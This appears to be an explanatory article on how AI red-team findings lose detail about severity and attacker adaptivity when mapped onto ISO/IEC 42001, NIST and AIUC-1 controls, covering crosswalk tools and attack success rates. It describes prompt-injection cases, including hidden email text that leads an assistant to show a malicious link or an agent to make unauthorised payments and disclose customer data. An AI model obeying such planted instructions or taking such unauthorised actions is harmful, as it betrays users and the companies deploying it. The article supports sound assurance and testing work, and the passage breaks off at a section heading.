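# What is lost when AI red-team findings are translated into compliance controls

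## What do red teams produce, and what do compliance frameworks ask for?

Red teaming means testing an AI system by attacking it or trying to make it misbehave. Red teams produce findings, each of which documents a failure and the conditions under which it occurred. Compliance frameworks start from the organisation and list controls, which are requirements it says it meets and can show evidence for. These range from who is responsible for a risk assessment to how the organisation tests a system before release. The two dominant frameworks are ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, and the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

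Red teaming and compliance meet when a company files a red team's report as evidence for a control. The information most likely to be lost at that point is severity and adaptivity. Severity is how much harm a failure could cause, as distinct from how often it occurs. Adaptivity is the degree to which an attack succeeds because the attacker changes tactics after seeing the defence respond. Whether this information is kept depends partly on what testers include in a finding and partly on what a control requires people to record.

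### From war games to chatbots

The term "red team" comes from the Prussian army, which in 1812 adopted a tabletop war game with blue pieces for its own forces and red ones for the enemy. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the idea from there through the RAND Corporation's Cold War simulations, where red stood for the Soviet Union, to the US National Security Agency, which began sending red teams against classified computer systems in the 1980s. Red teaming eventually became part of security compliance. NIST's general catalogue of security controls, Special Publication 800-53, has for years included red-team exercises that "simulate attempts by adversaries to compromise organizational information systems".

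AI red teaming is more loosely defined. Majumdar and colleagues offer a working definition (structured testing for flaws and vulnerabilities, usually in a controlled setting and with the developer's cooperation) but report that the field has no consensus on scope, structure or assessment criteria. Participants at a December 2024 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) acknowledged that no best practices existed. Some practitioners even dispute that red teaming has to be adversarial. An outsider who reads "we red-teamed the model" therefore learns little about how much effort went into the testing.

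### The parts of a finding

Microsoft's AI red team, which dates from 2018, has published the scheme it uses to record what it finds. By October 2024 the team had run more than 80 operations covering over 100 products. The products in that account are old by now, but the scheme remains a useful anatomy. Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, divide a finding into five parts:

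- The system is the complete model or application under test.
- The actor is the person the testers imitate, who may be a scammer or an ordinary user with no bad intent.
- Tactics, techniques and procedures describe the attack at three levels of detail: its broad stages, the methods used at each stage, and the steps someone would need to reproduce it.
- The weakness is the vulnerability that makes the attack possible.
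- The impact is what follows downstream, for example stolen data or harmful content.

For example, a scammer might send an email with hidden text to someone who uses an AI assistant to summarise their email. The assistant treats the text as an instruction and shows the user a malicious link. The actor is the scammer. The technique is prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions contained in the data it is processing. The weakness is that language models often fail to distinguish instructions from data. The impact is harder to specify because it depends on where the link leads, but it could be data theft or malware installation.

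Bullwinkel and colleagues work through five real cases in this form. Without the attack steps, they look like this:

| System | Actor | Weakness | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model that reads images and text | Adversarial user | Insufficient safety training | Generation of illegal content |
| Large language model linked to speech software | Scammer | Insufficient safety training | A user falls for a scam, with possible financial loss or identity theft |
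| Chatbot | Distressed user | Improper safety training | Possible harm to the user's mental health |
| Image generator | Average user | Model bias | Content that may reinforce gender stereotypes |
| Video-processing application | Adversarial user | Server-side request forgery, a long-known software flaw | Unauthorised access privileges |

Three of the five cases (the illegal content, the scam and the distressed user) have nearly the same weakness, though their harms have little in common. Sorting the findings by weakness would group them together. Only the impact column distinguishes them, and it describes each impact in a phrase without grading its severity. The Microsoft team clearly considers grading useful, since the guidelines it was drafting for conversations with distressed users separate potential harms by severity, but the general scheme has no field for it.

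The scheme also has no place for failed attempts, since it records a procedure as the route that worked. In the first case, the model "usually" refused requests typed as text and "often" complied when the instructions were inside an image, but the published account gives no counts. In the image-generator case, by contrast, the testers ran each prompt 50 times and labelled the results by hand. Another of the team's operations began with reconnaissance of an application's internal functions. The testers then planted instructions that made the model write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data. Each step used what the previous one had found. A reader can repeat the finished chain, but cannot see how many attempts failed before it, or how much of the success depended on a tester who could look at a refusal and try something else.

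A full report therefore needs the failed attempts and the tester's judgement of the outcome, as well as the five parts. Judging the outcome takes skill. Microsoft's testers found that a language model could reliably grade simple things, such as whether a reply contained hate speech. It was less reliable in medicine, cybersecurity and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, so they brought in subject-matter experts. Bullwinkel and colleagues also think the same harmful output is probably worse when an innocent user triggers it by accident than when an attacker works to extract it, so readers can't judge how bad a failure was from a transcript of the output alone.

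At Microsoft, the red team only identifies risks, and the product teams devise the mitigations. The product teams therefore depend on the written finding for whatever they know about the attack.

### Possible and frequent

A finding proves that something can happen, but it usually provides little information about how often. Suppose a tester gets a harmful answer on the fortieth try, having reworded the request after each refusal. The failure rate is not one in forty, because the tries were forty different attacks, each shaped by the reply to the last. A second tester who started from the final wording might succeed every time, or might not, because generative models are probabilistic and can refuse a prompt on one run and answer it on the next.

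Bullwinkel and colleagues list several unknowns that remain after a prompt has drawn out a harmful response. The tester may not know how likely the same prompt, or a similar one, is to do so again. The tester also does not know why the prompt worked, and so cannot tell which other approaches would work. Whether the response counts as harmful may depend on a detailed policy that different readers apply differently. Bullwinkel and colleagues contrast this with traditional security flaws, which a second engineer can usually reproduce, explain and rate for severity without much trouble. Compliance practice developed around those traditional flaws, which partly explains why AI findings fit it badly.

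Measuring how often a failure occurs requires keeping the inputs fixed and counting the results. Microsoft's open-source tool PyRIT runs attacks in bulk and helps estimate how likely a particular failure is. Safety benchmarks do something similar with a fixed set of prompts, which also lets people compare models. The usual output is an attack success rate, the share of attack goals judged to have been achieved in a test, though this number also leaves out information. Fixing the inputs also limits what a test can find, because a benchmark covers kinds of harm its designers already had in mind, while a red team can look for new ones.

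CSET wrote in 2025 that red teaming can prove a weakness exists, but cannot guarantee that there are none when testers find nothing. Its results are a snapshot of possible outcomes under specific conditions. In the same post, CSET objects that people hear "we will red-team this AI model for safety" as an assurance that the model will be safe afterwards, when it means only that someone will attempt a measurement.

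There is another reason not to read too much into the fact that an attack succeeded. Bullwinkel and colleagues cite theoretical and experimental work showing that if a language model has any non-zero probability of producing an output, a long enough prompt exists that will elicit it. If that holds in general, we should largely expect attacks to succeed, and the informative parts of a finding are how much the attack cost and what the attacker gained. Microsoft's testers similarly conclude that since no system is unbreakable, the practical aim is to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker.

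### ISO/IEC 42001 and its certificate

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, was the first international standard to set requirements for an "AI management system". This term means the policies, responsibilities, processes and records an organisation uses to run its AI work. The standard has the same basic structure as ISO 9001, for quality, and ISO/IEC 27001, for information security, and all three follow a cycle of planning, acting, checking the result and making corrections. This outline follows *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (Dhiman, 2026), which compares the standard with the NIST framework and the European Union's AI Act.

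The standard's requirements are in Clauses 4 to 10. The planning clause requires an organisation to design processes for assessing the risks of its AI, treating those risks, and assessing the impact of its AI systems on individuals and society. According to IAPP's *ISO standard offers AI Management System template*, an explainer from a professional association for privacy and AI governance, the impact assessment must include the system's intended use and any "foreseeable misuse". iTeh Standards' *Information technology*, a catalogue entry for the standard, lists later clauses on monitoring, internal audit, management review, and corrective action when something does not conform.

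Annex A adds 38 controls under nine objectives. An organisation compares these with the risks it has identified, then produces a Statement of Applicability, which lists the controls it has adopted and explains why it included or excluded each one. The other annexes are supporting material: guidance on applying the controls, a catalogue of risk sources such as model drift (the gradual loss of accuracy as the world comes to differ from the training data), and notes on particular sectors.

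None of the 38 controls is specifically about red teaming. The closest is the control on verification and validation, which has the organisation define and document how it tests an AI system and specify criteria for using those tests. A red-team report can serve as evidence for this control, but so can the results of a fixed list of test questions. Attacks could also count as "foreseeable misuse", but the organisation first decides which misuse it foresees. If a bank's risk assessment lists hostile documents as a threat to its chatbot, an auditor can reasonably ask to see the test. If the assessment leaves them out, the auditor has to argue that they should have been included, which is harder.

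Certification to ISO 42001 is voluntary. An accredited body audits the organisation and issues a certificate, typically valid for three years, with annual surveillance audits in between. According to *ISO 42001 explained*, by the accredited certifier DQS, the organisation builds and runs the management system, and the certifier verifies it against the standard. The certificate therefore covers the organisation's processes and does not certify that any model resists attack.

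For example, in July 2026 Suprema, a South Korean maker of biometric access systems, obtained certification for the AI in its door terminals and access-control platform. Lagonsin (2026), in *Suprema wins AI governance certification for access control*, reports that the auditors examined policies, accountability structures, risk controls and oversight practices, and notes that the standard covers a company's governance of AI, not the performance of individual products. A hospital choosing door locks can learn from the certificate that Suprema's AI governance met the standard, but not how often a terminal would open for an impostor.

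The certificate still matters. Majumdar and colleagues argue that red teaming becomes a performance unless an organisation tracks the issues it raises, ranks them by risk, fixes them and checks that the fixes have not caused new problems. A management system is designed for this work. It assigns each problem an owner, and an auditor returns the following year to ask about it. Without such a system, even an excellent red team may produce a report that nobody acts on.

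In July 2025, ISO published ISO/IEC 42006, which adds requirements for bodies that certify organisations to ISO/IEC 42001, so that they have the necessary competence and rigour (ISO, 2025). BSI, the British national standards body, presented it as protection against a "wild west" of unchecked providers. Better auditors may well ask better questions about testing, but they still certify only the management system.

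### The NIST framework and its Generative AI Profile

NIST released its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* on 26 January 2023 for voluntary use. NIST does not certify organisations against it, and they attest to their own alignment. The framework has four core functions. Govern covers policy, roles and culture. Map identifies the context in which a system operates and the risks that arise there, Measure assesses those risks, and Manage covers deciding how to respond to them and continuing to monitor them. Govern applies across all of an organisation's risk management, while the other three can apply to a particular system at a particular stage of its life. A finding about one product therefore fits more naturally into this framework than into a standard about the organisation as a whole.

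The four functions break down into 72 detailed items. One of them, under Measure, has the organisation evaluate and document the security and resilience of its AI system, without prescribing a method. NIST describes AI risks as "high- or low-probability" and "high- or low-impact", so an organisation can record an unlikely catastrophe, but little in the framework requires it to.

NIST names red teaming in a companion document to the framework, the Generative AI Profile (NIST AI 600-1), released on 26 July 2024. The profile identifies twelve areas of risk that generative AI creates or worsens, and suggests more than two hundred actions under the framework's four functions. Several of these actions involve red teaming, including tests of resilience against attacks such as prompt injection. The profile also advises organisations to analyse red-team results further before using them in governance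 and risk management. But the profile is voluntary, and an organisation can claim alignment with the framework without following this advice.

Dhiman notes that although the framework is voluntary, US agencies and procurement processes increasingly treat it as an expected baseline. Colorado's original AI law, which the state repealed and replaced in 2026, recognised both the framework and ISO/IEC 42001 as a basis for a legal defence. When a contract or lawsuit depends on whether a company aligns with a framework, the company has a reason to collect evidence for each item. It can then reuse that evidence through a crosswalk, a table that links the items of one framework to those of another. Dhiman warns that such tables can make the two frameworks look interchangeable, even though one governs an organisation and the other organises the management of risk.

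Version 1.0 was still the current text in late 2026. NIST's main page on the subject, *AI Risk Management Framework*, states that a revision is under way, and in August 2026 NIST still described the new version as in progress. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 had told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. None of those instructions concerns adversarial testing. *NIST AI RMF 1.0* (Saxton, 2026), an independent crosswalk that Saxton checked on 10 November, still uses the 2023 items.

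Some recent NIST publications use the abbreviation "SI" because a presidential order of September 2026 directed federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence", as Giella (2026) explains in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. NIST's framework has kept its old name so far, even on the agency's retitled topic page, *Super intelligence* (2017). But the new term appears in a draft directly relevant to red teaming, a taxonomy of attacks on "SI systems" and the corresponding mitigations, with a focus on agents. NIST (2026) released it on 9 November and invited comments until 18 December. The taxonomy classifies attacks by the stage of a system's life at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. If testers and compliance staff both adopted it, a finding could at least keep a description of its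 attacker when testers passed it to compliance staff.

### A red-teaming standard in preparation

ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are also writing a technical specification on red teaming itself, ISO/IEC TS 42119-7, as part of a series on AI testing. Its planned scope, according to *ISO/IEC AWI TS 42119-7*, an entry in the catalogue of the Serbian standards institute (ISS), includes terminology, how to identify risks and attack vectors, and methods for planning and carrying out an assessment. The project began on 15 April 2025. More than a year later, *Artificial intelligence*, the project's page on the site of the German standards body DIN, still listed it as an approved work item, meaning the committee had agreed to write it but had not yet published it.

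Other parts of the series are further along. Part 2, the overview of AI testing, came out in November 2025 (iTeh Standards, *Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2*, 2025). Part 8, on assessing the quality and safety of systems that generate text, has reached a working-group draft. Its methods include red teaming, and ISO says it builds on part 7. For now, an auditor who receives a red-team report has no published ISO/IEC specification of AI red teaming to compare it with, and has to rely on the organisation's own account of what testing would have been sufficient.

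## How does a finding become an entry against a control?

An organisation that wants to use a red-team report as compliance evidence has to connect what the testers saw to a numbered item in a framework. The translation has up to six steps, although a company can merge or skip some of them:

1. The raw transcript contains everything the tester and the system did, including the system's refusals and any actions it took in other software.
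2. The written finding documents one failure.
3. The category label gives the type of failure or attack, such as prompt injection.
4. The control number ties that type to an item in a framework.
5. The status shows whether the organisation meets the control.
6. The summary for management or an auditor combines many statuses, often into a percentage.

Each version of the finding is shorter than the last and easier to compare with other entries. That helps someone who oversees fifty systems, but at every step somebody decides what to leave out.

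### An invented example

Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its customer mailbox and its payment system. Testers run 400 fixed tests, each a hostile email written in advance, and the agent fails three. It discloses a customer's name in two of them and makes an unauthorised payment in the third. A tester who adapts the attack over six hours then gets the agent to make an unauthorised payment in 4 of 5 fresh campaigns. A campaign is one complete attempt, however many emails it takes.

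A careful tester writes all of this down. All the failures came from instructions hidden in emails, so a compliance analyst labels them "prompt injection" and links that label to ISO/IEC 42001's control on verification and validation, A.6.2.4. The company sets its own criterion for that control and has chosen a pass rate of at least 99 percent on fixed tests. The agent passed 397 of 400, or 99.25 percent, so the analyst marks the control "met". The board later reads that the company meets 36 of 38 controls.

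The table shows what a reader could learn from each record alone.

| Fact | Transcript | Written finding | Category label | Control number | Status | Summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of every attempt, including failed ones | Yes | No | No | No | No | No |
| The tester adapted over six hours | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| 4 of 5 campaigns reached the payment | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
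| One failure moved money and two disclosed names | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| The agent failed 3 of 400 fixed tests | Yes | Yes | No | No | Only that at least 99 percent passed | No |
| The attack was prompt injection | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
| The company tests its AI system | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only as part of a total |

Most of the information is lost when the finding is given a category label. The status restores a little of it, because the analyst went back to the test results to set it. But the company's criterion covers only the fixed tests, so the status would be the same whether the adaptive attack succeeded in all five campaigns or in none.

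The finding lost detail in this example even though nobody lied or deleted anything. The company could have preserved more of it with separate labels for disclosures and payments, or with a criterion that allowed no unauthorised payments. How much of a finding survives therefore depends on the labels and criteria people choose, and increasingly on the labels that software assigns.

### Automatic crosswalks

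HackerOne, a security company that offers AI red teaming, now produces these links automatically. Gautam writes in *Advancing AI Red Teaming* that security teams produce accurate findings that governance staff cannot readily use, and that the two sides reconcile their records by spreadsheet. HackerOne's software is meant to solve this problem. It cross-references each accepted finding with several frameworks, including NIST's and MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attack techniques against AI, and the links appear in the engagement report.

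Gautam says that when an attacker injects a prompt and then escalates through a chain of tools, filing the finding under a category designed for web applications "loses critical context about how the system actually failed". HackerOne therefore uses newer categories from two lists of common risks published by the security organisation OWASP, one for language-model applications and one for agents. These categories include abuse of tools and failures of trust between agents, so they should describe the email agent's payment better than a web category would. But the *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) argues that ATLAS, the OWASP lists and NIST's taxonomy of attacks each cover "only slices" of the threats to AI systems.

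An open handbook for AI red teamers shows the mechanics more plainly, because its chapter *Compliance and Standards* prints the code. A short script reads a report from Garak, a tool that scans language models for vulnerabilities, and turns its failures into control numbers:

- The script keeps only the entries marked "fail". The passes disappear at this point, and with them any chance of calculating a failure rate.
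- It searches the name of each failed test for keywords. A name that contains "injection", for example, goes into the prompt-injection category.
- It looks up the category in a fixed list of controls from ISO/IEC 42001, the NIST framework and European law.
- It prints the test's name, a short note, the "violated controls" and a remedy. The remedy is always output filtering for the category in question.

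The result has no field for severity, the number of attempts or the attacker's effort. If Garak's test names contained "injection", the email agent's two disclosures and its payment would all receive the same controls and remedy. Output filtering might catch a customer's name before the agent sends it, but it would not obviously stop a payment.

Keyword matching also fails in a simpler way. The handbook lists controls for attacks that disguise instructions with an encoding, but the matching rules never assign findings to that category. One of the handbook's two sample failures is such an attack, and the script marks it for manual review. That may be the better outcome, since a person then has to look at it.

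The same chapter includes code for the last two steps. One function labels a model "VULNERABLE" if it failed any test and "VERIFIED" if it failed none. The email agent would be "VULNERABLE" under this rule, even though it met the 99 percent criterion above. The stricter rule does flag the problem, but an agent that disclosed one name would get the same label as one that anyone willing to spend six hours could induce to pay them. A separate dashboard stores a status and a line of evidence for each control. In the handbook's example, the evidence is that a scan "found 3 critical issues". The dashboard's printed report shows the percentage of controls met and a tick or a cross for each one, but omits the evidence.

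This is teaching code, and a company's production system may well do better. The code is still a useful example because commercial products rarely show their rules for assigning controls.

### Whether the controls fit

The handbook's script assigns jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules, to ISO control A.7.2. The handbook calls this control "Vulnerability Management", but its actual title is "Data for development and enhancement of AI system". The dashboard lists five ISO and NIST controls, all with the wrong titles. The right-hand column below follows NIST's published crosswalk between its framework and ISO/IEC 42001.

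| Control | Title in the handbook | Actual subject |
|---|---|---|
| ISO A.7.2 | Vulnerability Management | Data for developing and enhancing the AI system |
| ISO A.8.4 | Model Reliability | Communication of incidents |
| ISO A.9.3 | Data Lifecycle | Objectives for responsible use |
| NIST Measure 2.6 | Privacy Risk Management | Evaluation for safety risks |
| NIST Manage 2.4 | Risk Tracking | Ways to override or deactivate a system that departs from its intended use |

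Controls have owners, so a finding filed under the wrong control number can go to the wrong person. A jailbreak filed under A.7.2, for example, goes to whoever manages development data. If that person does not recognise the problem as theirs, the finding may stay in the register with no one working on it.

The script's choice has some support. NIST itself links Measure 2.7, on security and resilience, to the ISO guidance on development data and to six other entries. Attackers can tamper with training data, and developers sometimes fix jailbreaks by training on new examples. But most red-team results fit best under verification and validation, ISO's testing control, which NIST lists under Measure 2.6, on safety, and not under Measure 2.7. An analyst who files an attack as a security matter and then follows NIST's table will therefore miss that control.

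*The Only Public Crosswalk to ISO 42001 Names Zero of Its Controls* (2026), from Tesseract Academy, a consultancy that sells audits of such claims, counts 281 links in NIST's table. Of these, 202 lead to the guidance in Annex B, 79 to the standard's main clauses, and none to the Annex A controls that a Statement of Applicability has to cover. The numbering of the two annexes corresponds, so it is usually easy to match Annex B guidance to an Annex A control, but a tool that prints Annex A numbers must have got them from somewhere other than the table. The table also refers to the final draft of the standard rather than the published edition.

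Promptfoo, an open-source tool for testing AI applications, has a different problem, which is that some of its tests don't match the items they are assigned to. Promptfoo's *NIST AI Risk Management Framework* assigns its automated attacks to items under NIST's Measure function. Its "excessive agency" test checks whether the AI takes unauthorised actions, so it would be the obvious test for the email agent. Promptfoo assigns this test to 13 different items, and some of those assignments are hard to defend. Measure 3.3, for instance, concerns ways for users to report problems and appeal outcomes, and no attack on a model can show whether a company has a complaints process. Promptfoo acknowledges in its limitations section that this item also needs organisational procedures. It also assigns tests for leaks of personal data to Measure 2.2, which is about evaluations that involve human subjects.

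Promptfoo's grouping for ISO/IEC 42001 does the opposite and puts many tests under one heading. Promptfoo's *ISO 42001* sorts its tests into seven "risk domains" rather than the nine objectives of Annex A, and offers a "report card" at the end. The safety domain contains tests for chemical and biological weapons, violent crime and malicious code. These failures could cause very different amounts of harm, so someone who sees only that an application failed on "safety" learns little about how serious the failure is.

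HITRUST, an organisation that certifies information security, maps its requirement for "security evaluations such as AI red teaming" to one paragraph of ISO/IEC 42001's clause on operational planning. The mapping covers the practice of red teaming but not individual findings, so a company can satisfy this kind of requirement whatever the red team finds. HITRUST's crosswalk is more candid than most in warning that HITRUST requirements "support but may not fully cover" the matching ISO text, but several of its rows cite headings that are not in the standard. For example, one row places "Overview of AI and AI systems" in Clause 5, which contains the standard's leadership requirements.

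Both frameworks have a place to record severity. Under NIST's Map 5.1, organizations record the likelihood and magnitude of each identified impact, and NIST links this item to ISO's risk and impact assessments. But none of the handbook's mappings lead to Map 5.1, and Promptfoo's mappings cover only the Measure function. Someone would have to add the payment to the risk assessment by hand, as a second entry.

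### AIUC-1, a certificate with attacks built in

AIUC-1, a newer standard for AI agents from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), avoids several of these problems because it explicitly requires adversarial testing. LatticeFlow's *AIUC-1 / AI Agent Standard*, which restates the January 2026 version, lists 49 controls in six risk areas. Control B001 calls for qualified third parties to test the agent's resistance to hostile inputs. Other controls require third-party tests at least every three months for particular failures, including hallucinations, harmful outputs and unauthorised tool use.

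In *What is AIUC-1?* (2026), Sigman, who works for the audit firm Schellman, explains that an AIUC-1 certificate covers a specific deployment, unlike an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Sigman describes a process of roughly four to eight weeks. AIUC first looks for gaps in the company's policies and safeguards, then helps to close them, then attacks the system, and an independent audit follows. BSI is one of the bodies that audit the operational controls. Because testing comes after the repairs, the results describe the repaired system, which is the one customers will use. However, AIUC has helped to prepare the system it tests, which is a reason to want the later audit to be independent.

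These controls classify the email agent's failures separately. Disclosing a customer's name falls under A006, which covers leaks of personal data. The payment falls under D003, which restricts unsafe use of tools, and D004 covers the third-party tests of that restriction. Someone who saw only the control numbers would know that one failure involved information and the other an action.

AIUC works through a very similar case in *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, its response to a consultation by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. In the hypothetical, an agent attempts an unauthorised refund. The company submits its tool permissions, transaction limits and logs as evidence for D003, and an independent tester attempts unauthorised actions under D004. The report then records the acceptance criteria,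 the findings, the repair and retest, the residual risk and the conditions of approval. The financial institution itself decides whether the residual risk is acceptable.

A report like that would preserve most of what the table above shows being lost, but the control numbers alone would not. In LatticeFlow's wording, D004 specifies who tests and how often, but not how long the tester should persist or whether they should adapt, so a vendor could meet it with 400 fixed emails a quarter. The two controls in the "Society" area, which cover cyberattacks and catastrophic misuse such as chemical or biological weapons, require documented guardrails, but these risks have no third-party testing control of their own, although hallucinations have one.

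### Why relabelling cannot add information

It is tempting to think that a finding gains something when it acquires a control number, since it now has a place in a recognised framework. Information theory sets a limit on this. Let X be what happened in the test, Y the written finding and Z the control number. Suppose the analyst who chooses Z sees only Y. The data processing inequality then states that

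I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y)

where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. The control number cannot reveal more about the test than the written finding did.

The proof is short. The information that Y and Z together give about X can be split in two ways:

I(X; Y) + I(X; Z | Y) = I(X; Z) + I(X; Y | Z)

The bar means "given". The second term on the left is zero because Z adds no information about X for someone who already has Y. The second term on the right cannot be negative, so I(X; Z) is at most I(X; Y). That term is exactly the size of the loss, which is how much someone who has only the control number could still learn about X from the written finding.

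Translation loses information when it gives different types of finding the same number. If every type had its own number, a reader with the key could translate back and nothing would be lost. For a failure picked at random from the email agent's three, the odds are two to one that it was a disclosure rather than the payment, which is about 0.92 bits of uncertainty. The AIUC-1 numbers A006 and D003 remove all of that uncertainty, while the label "prompt injection" removes none because it applies to all three failures.

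Putting several findings under one label does little harm when the company would respond to them all in the same way, as it would to the two disclosures, even though they involved different customers. Grouping findings does damage when they call for different decisions. A company might reasonably launch an agent that occasionally reveals a name and fix the problem later, but the payment should probably stop the launch. If one category covers both, the company can't tell from the category whether to launch.

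Copying a result to several items adds no new evidence. When Promptfoo's test for unauthorised actions counts toward 13 items, a dashboard may show 13 entries, but they all come from one type of test.

The inequality has two limits. First, it assumes that the analyst knows nothing beyond the written finding. An analyst who also knows that the agent can pay out $50,000 at a time can add that to the entry, even if the tester left it out. Relabelling alone would not have supplied that fact, which comes from the analyst's knowledge of the payment system. Second, the inequality measures how much information a record contains, not how useful it is to a given reader. A sixty-page report contains more information than a control number, but the number may be what gets the right engineer involved.

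### Who reads the original?

Defenders of crosswalks can fairly reply that the company can keep the original report and use the crosswalk as an index to it. Gautam writes that a finding now carries its "full compliance lineage", from the attack technique through the category to the framework. If the links work in both directions, an auditor who doubts an entry can trace it back to the evidence, which a spreadsheet typed from memory doesn't allow. The index may also draw attention to findings that people would otherwise ignore. According to *Compliance and Standards*, executives may shrug at "I hacked the chatbot" but will fund a fix for a breach of the EU AI Act.

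This is a good argument for keeping crosswalks, and it answers the charge that they destroy information. But it doesn't show that people read the original finding. Gautam gives no figures on how often they open it, and access varies widely. The engineer who has to fix the fault will probably read the full finding. An internal auditor can ask for it but may check only a sample of entries. A board member normally sees the summary. A customer may see only the certificate, which is why Tesseract Academy advises buyers to request the Statement of Applicability too, though even that lists controls and not test results.

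A full transcript shows how to carry out the attack, so there are sound reasons to restrict access to it. AIUC-1's control B003 limits the release of technical details that could help an attacker. Outsiders therefore have to rely on a shorter version, and they cannot always rerun the test instead. Srivastava, Janardhan and Jauhari (2026) point out in *A Systematic Review of Algorithmic Red Teaming Methodologies for Assurance and Security* that an attack success rate is specific to one session and that an auditor may be unable to reproduce it.

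The status also affects whether anyone reads the report. When an entry is red, people ask why, and somebody will probably open the report to find out. The email agent's entry is green, so although it has a working link to the six-hour attack, nothing on the dashboard gives a busy reader a reason to click. Traceability is therefore weakest in the case that matters most here, when a serious finding sits behind a control that the company has marked as met.

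AIUC sensibly suggests giving boards, supervisors, auditors and engineers different levels of detail from the same evidence. The difficulty is deciding what the shortest version must contain. For the email agent, one sentence scarcely longer than some control titles would be enough: "A tester who adapted over six hours obtained an unauthorised payment in four of five campaigns."

### Relationships with a type

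Crosswalks can also define their links more precisely. Scarfone, Souppaya and Fagan (2024) set out NIST's method for this in *Mapping Relationships Between Documentary Standards, Regulations, Frameworks, and Guidelines* (NIST IR 8477). They wrote it for cybersecurity and privacy documents, but it should work for others. In ordinary mappings, they object, a link shows only that two items are related, which could mean that they are equivalent, that they overlap, or that one is a prerequisite for the other. To find out which, the user has to read both originals, which is the work the table was supposed to save. They use the term "concept crosswalk" only for mappings of this kind, and NIST's own table for ISO/IEC 42001 is an example.

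Scarfone and colleagues ask mappers to first write down who will use the mapping, why, which kinds of item it connects, which direction it runs and how complete it is. The mapper then chooses a style of relationship. In the "supportive" style, one item helps achieve another, and the mapper can specify how. The examples in this table apply Scarfone and colleagues' definitions to the controls discussed above.

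| Relationship | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Supports (example of) | One way to achieve the other item, which is also achievable without it | Red teaming supports ISO's verification and validation control |
| Supports (integral to) | A necessary part of the other item | An outside attack on the agent's tools supports AIUC-1's D004 |
| Supports (precedes) | A prerequisite that is not itself part of the other item | Defining risk categories (AIUC-1's C001) comes before testing across them (C002) |

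The first two rows differ in a way that an untyped crosswalk does not show. A company can meet the ISO control without any red teaming, but it cannot meet D004 without third-party tests of the agent's use of tools. A buyer who saw the types would know which certificate implied that someone had tried to misuse those tools.

Another style, borrowed from set theory, records whether one item is a subset of another, a superset of it or equal to it, or whether the two intersect or have no relationship. The mapper also states whether the comparison concerns wording, meaning or the results of putting the items into practice. Scarfone and colleagues describe two requirements that are nearly identical, except that one refers to "users" and the other to "individuals". The requirements intersect in wording but are equal in meaning, provided the two documents use those words for the same people.

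None of this guarantees a good mapping. The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM)* (2026) applies the method to ISO/IEC 42001 and links the verification and validation control to three of its own controls. All three links, like most others in the mapping, are "intersects with" at a strength of 5. Scarfone and colleagues recommend the set-theory style for documents where such links are relatively few, because an intersection shows that two items overlap but not how. Still, the mapping would have exposed the handbook's mistake, because the only two controls it links to A.7.2 cover data quality and data sources, and neither concerns jailbreaks.

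Red-team findings can be evidence for or against a control, but NIST's method has no link type for that distinction. The email agent report is evidence for one control, because it shows that the company tests its systems, and against another, because it shows that the restrictions on payments do not hold. Without a type to separate them, both links look the same. NIST's nearest type is "contrary", but it describes two items whose content conflicts, such as rules that contradict each other. The method allows an organisation to define its own types. Scarfone and colleagues also advise mappers to write a rationale for each link, which would be a natural place to mention the payment and the six hours.

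These additions are easy to lose. Scarfone and colleagues note that anyone can turn a typed mapping into a plain crosswalk by omitting the types, and software can do so automatically. Going the other way takes an expert, because converting an "intersects with" link into a supportive one means going back to the two documents and working out how they overlap.

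## What does an attack success rate leave out?

The attack success rate (ASR) is the part of a red-team report that compliance staff can most easily copy into a control record, because it is a single percentage that they can compare with a threshold and plot from quarter to quarter. For example, 0DIN, which sells automated security tests, ran 5,049 attack probes against one of Anthropic's models for its scorecard *claude-fable-5*. Of these, 33 succeeded, and 0DIN labelled the resulting ASR of 0.65 percent "Low Risk". Someone who copies that label into a register cannot tell whether the 33 successes produced mild insults or working malware.

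*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) discusses several weaknesses of the attack success rate (ASR) but keeps it because it is widely used, easy to interpret and suitable for comparison with earlier work. Those are good reasons, and compliance staff probably like the ASR for the same ones. But two percentages look alike even when they measure different things.

### What the rate estimates

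In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) ask when people can meaningfully compare two attack success rates. They start with a medical trial in which 65 percent of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, against 40 percent on the standard one. A doctor who concludes that the new treatment is better is making a claim about future patients. The trial would not support that claim if the researchers had followed one group for two years and the other for three. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that comparisons of attack success rates often contain a mistake of this kind.

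On their account, an ASR is an estimate of an underlying probability that attacks succeed. To specify which probability, testers need what they call a probabilistic threat model, with three parts:

- The success criteria define exactly which responses count as undesirable behaviour.
- The distribution of goals describes which harmful things attackers ask for, and how often they ask for each.
- The conditions cover the attacker's resources, information and constraints, such as whether they can practise on the target system.

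A real test only approximates this model. It uses a judge, either a person or software, in place of the success criteria, and a finite list of requests in place of the distribution of goals.

Chouldechova and colleagues then set two requirements for a meaningful comparison. Conceptual coherence means that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Two-year and three-year survival, for example, are not. Measurement validity means that each test measures its own probability accurately. Accuracy alone isn't enough, since a tester could count exactly how many responses contain the word "hibiscus" and learn nothing about safety.

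These requirements apply to rates that people want to compare. A red team that only wants to prove a failure is possible does not need a rate.

### How many attempts count as one?

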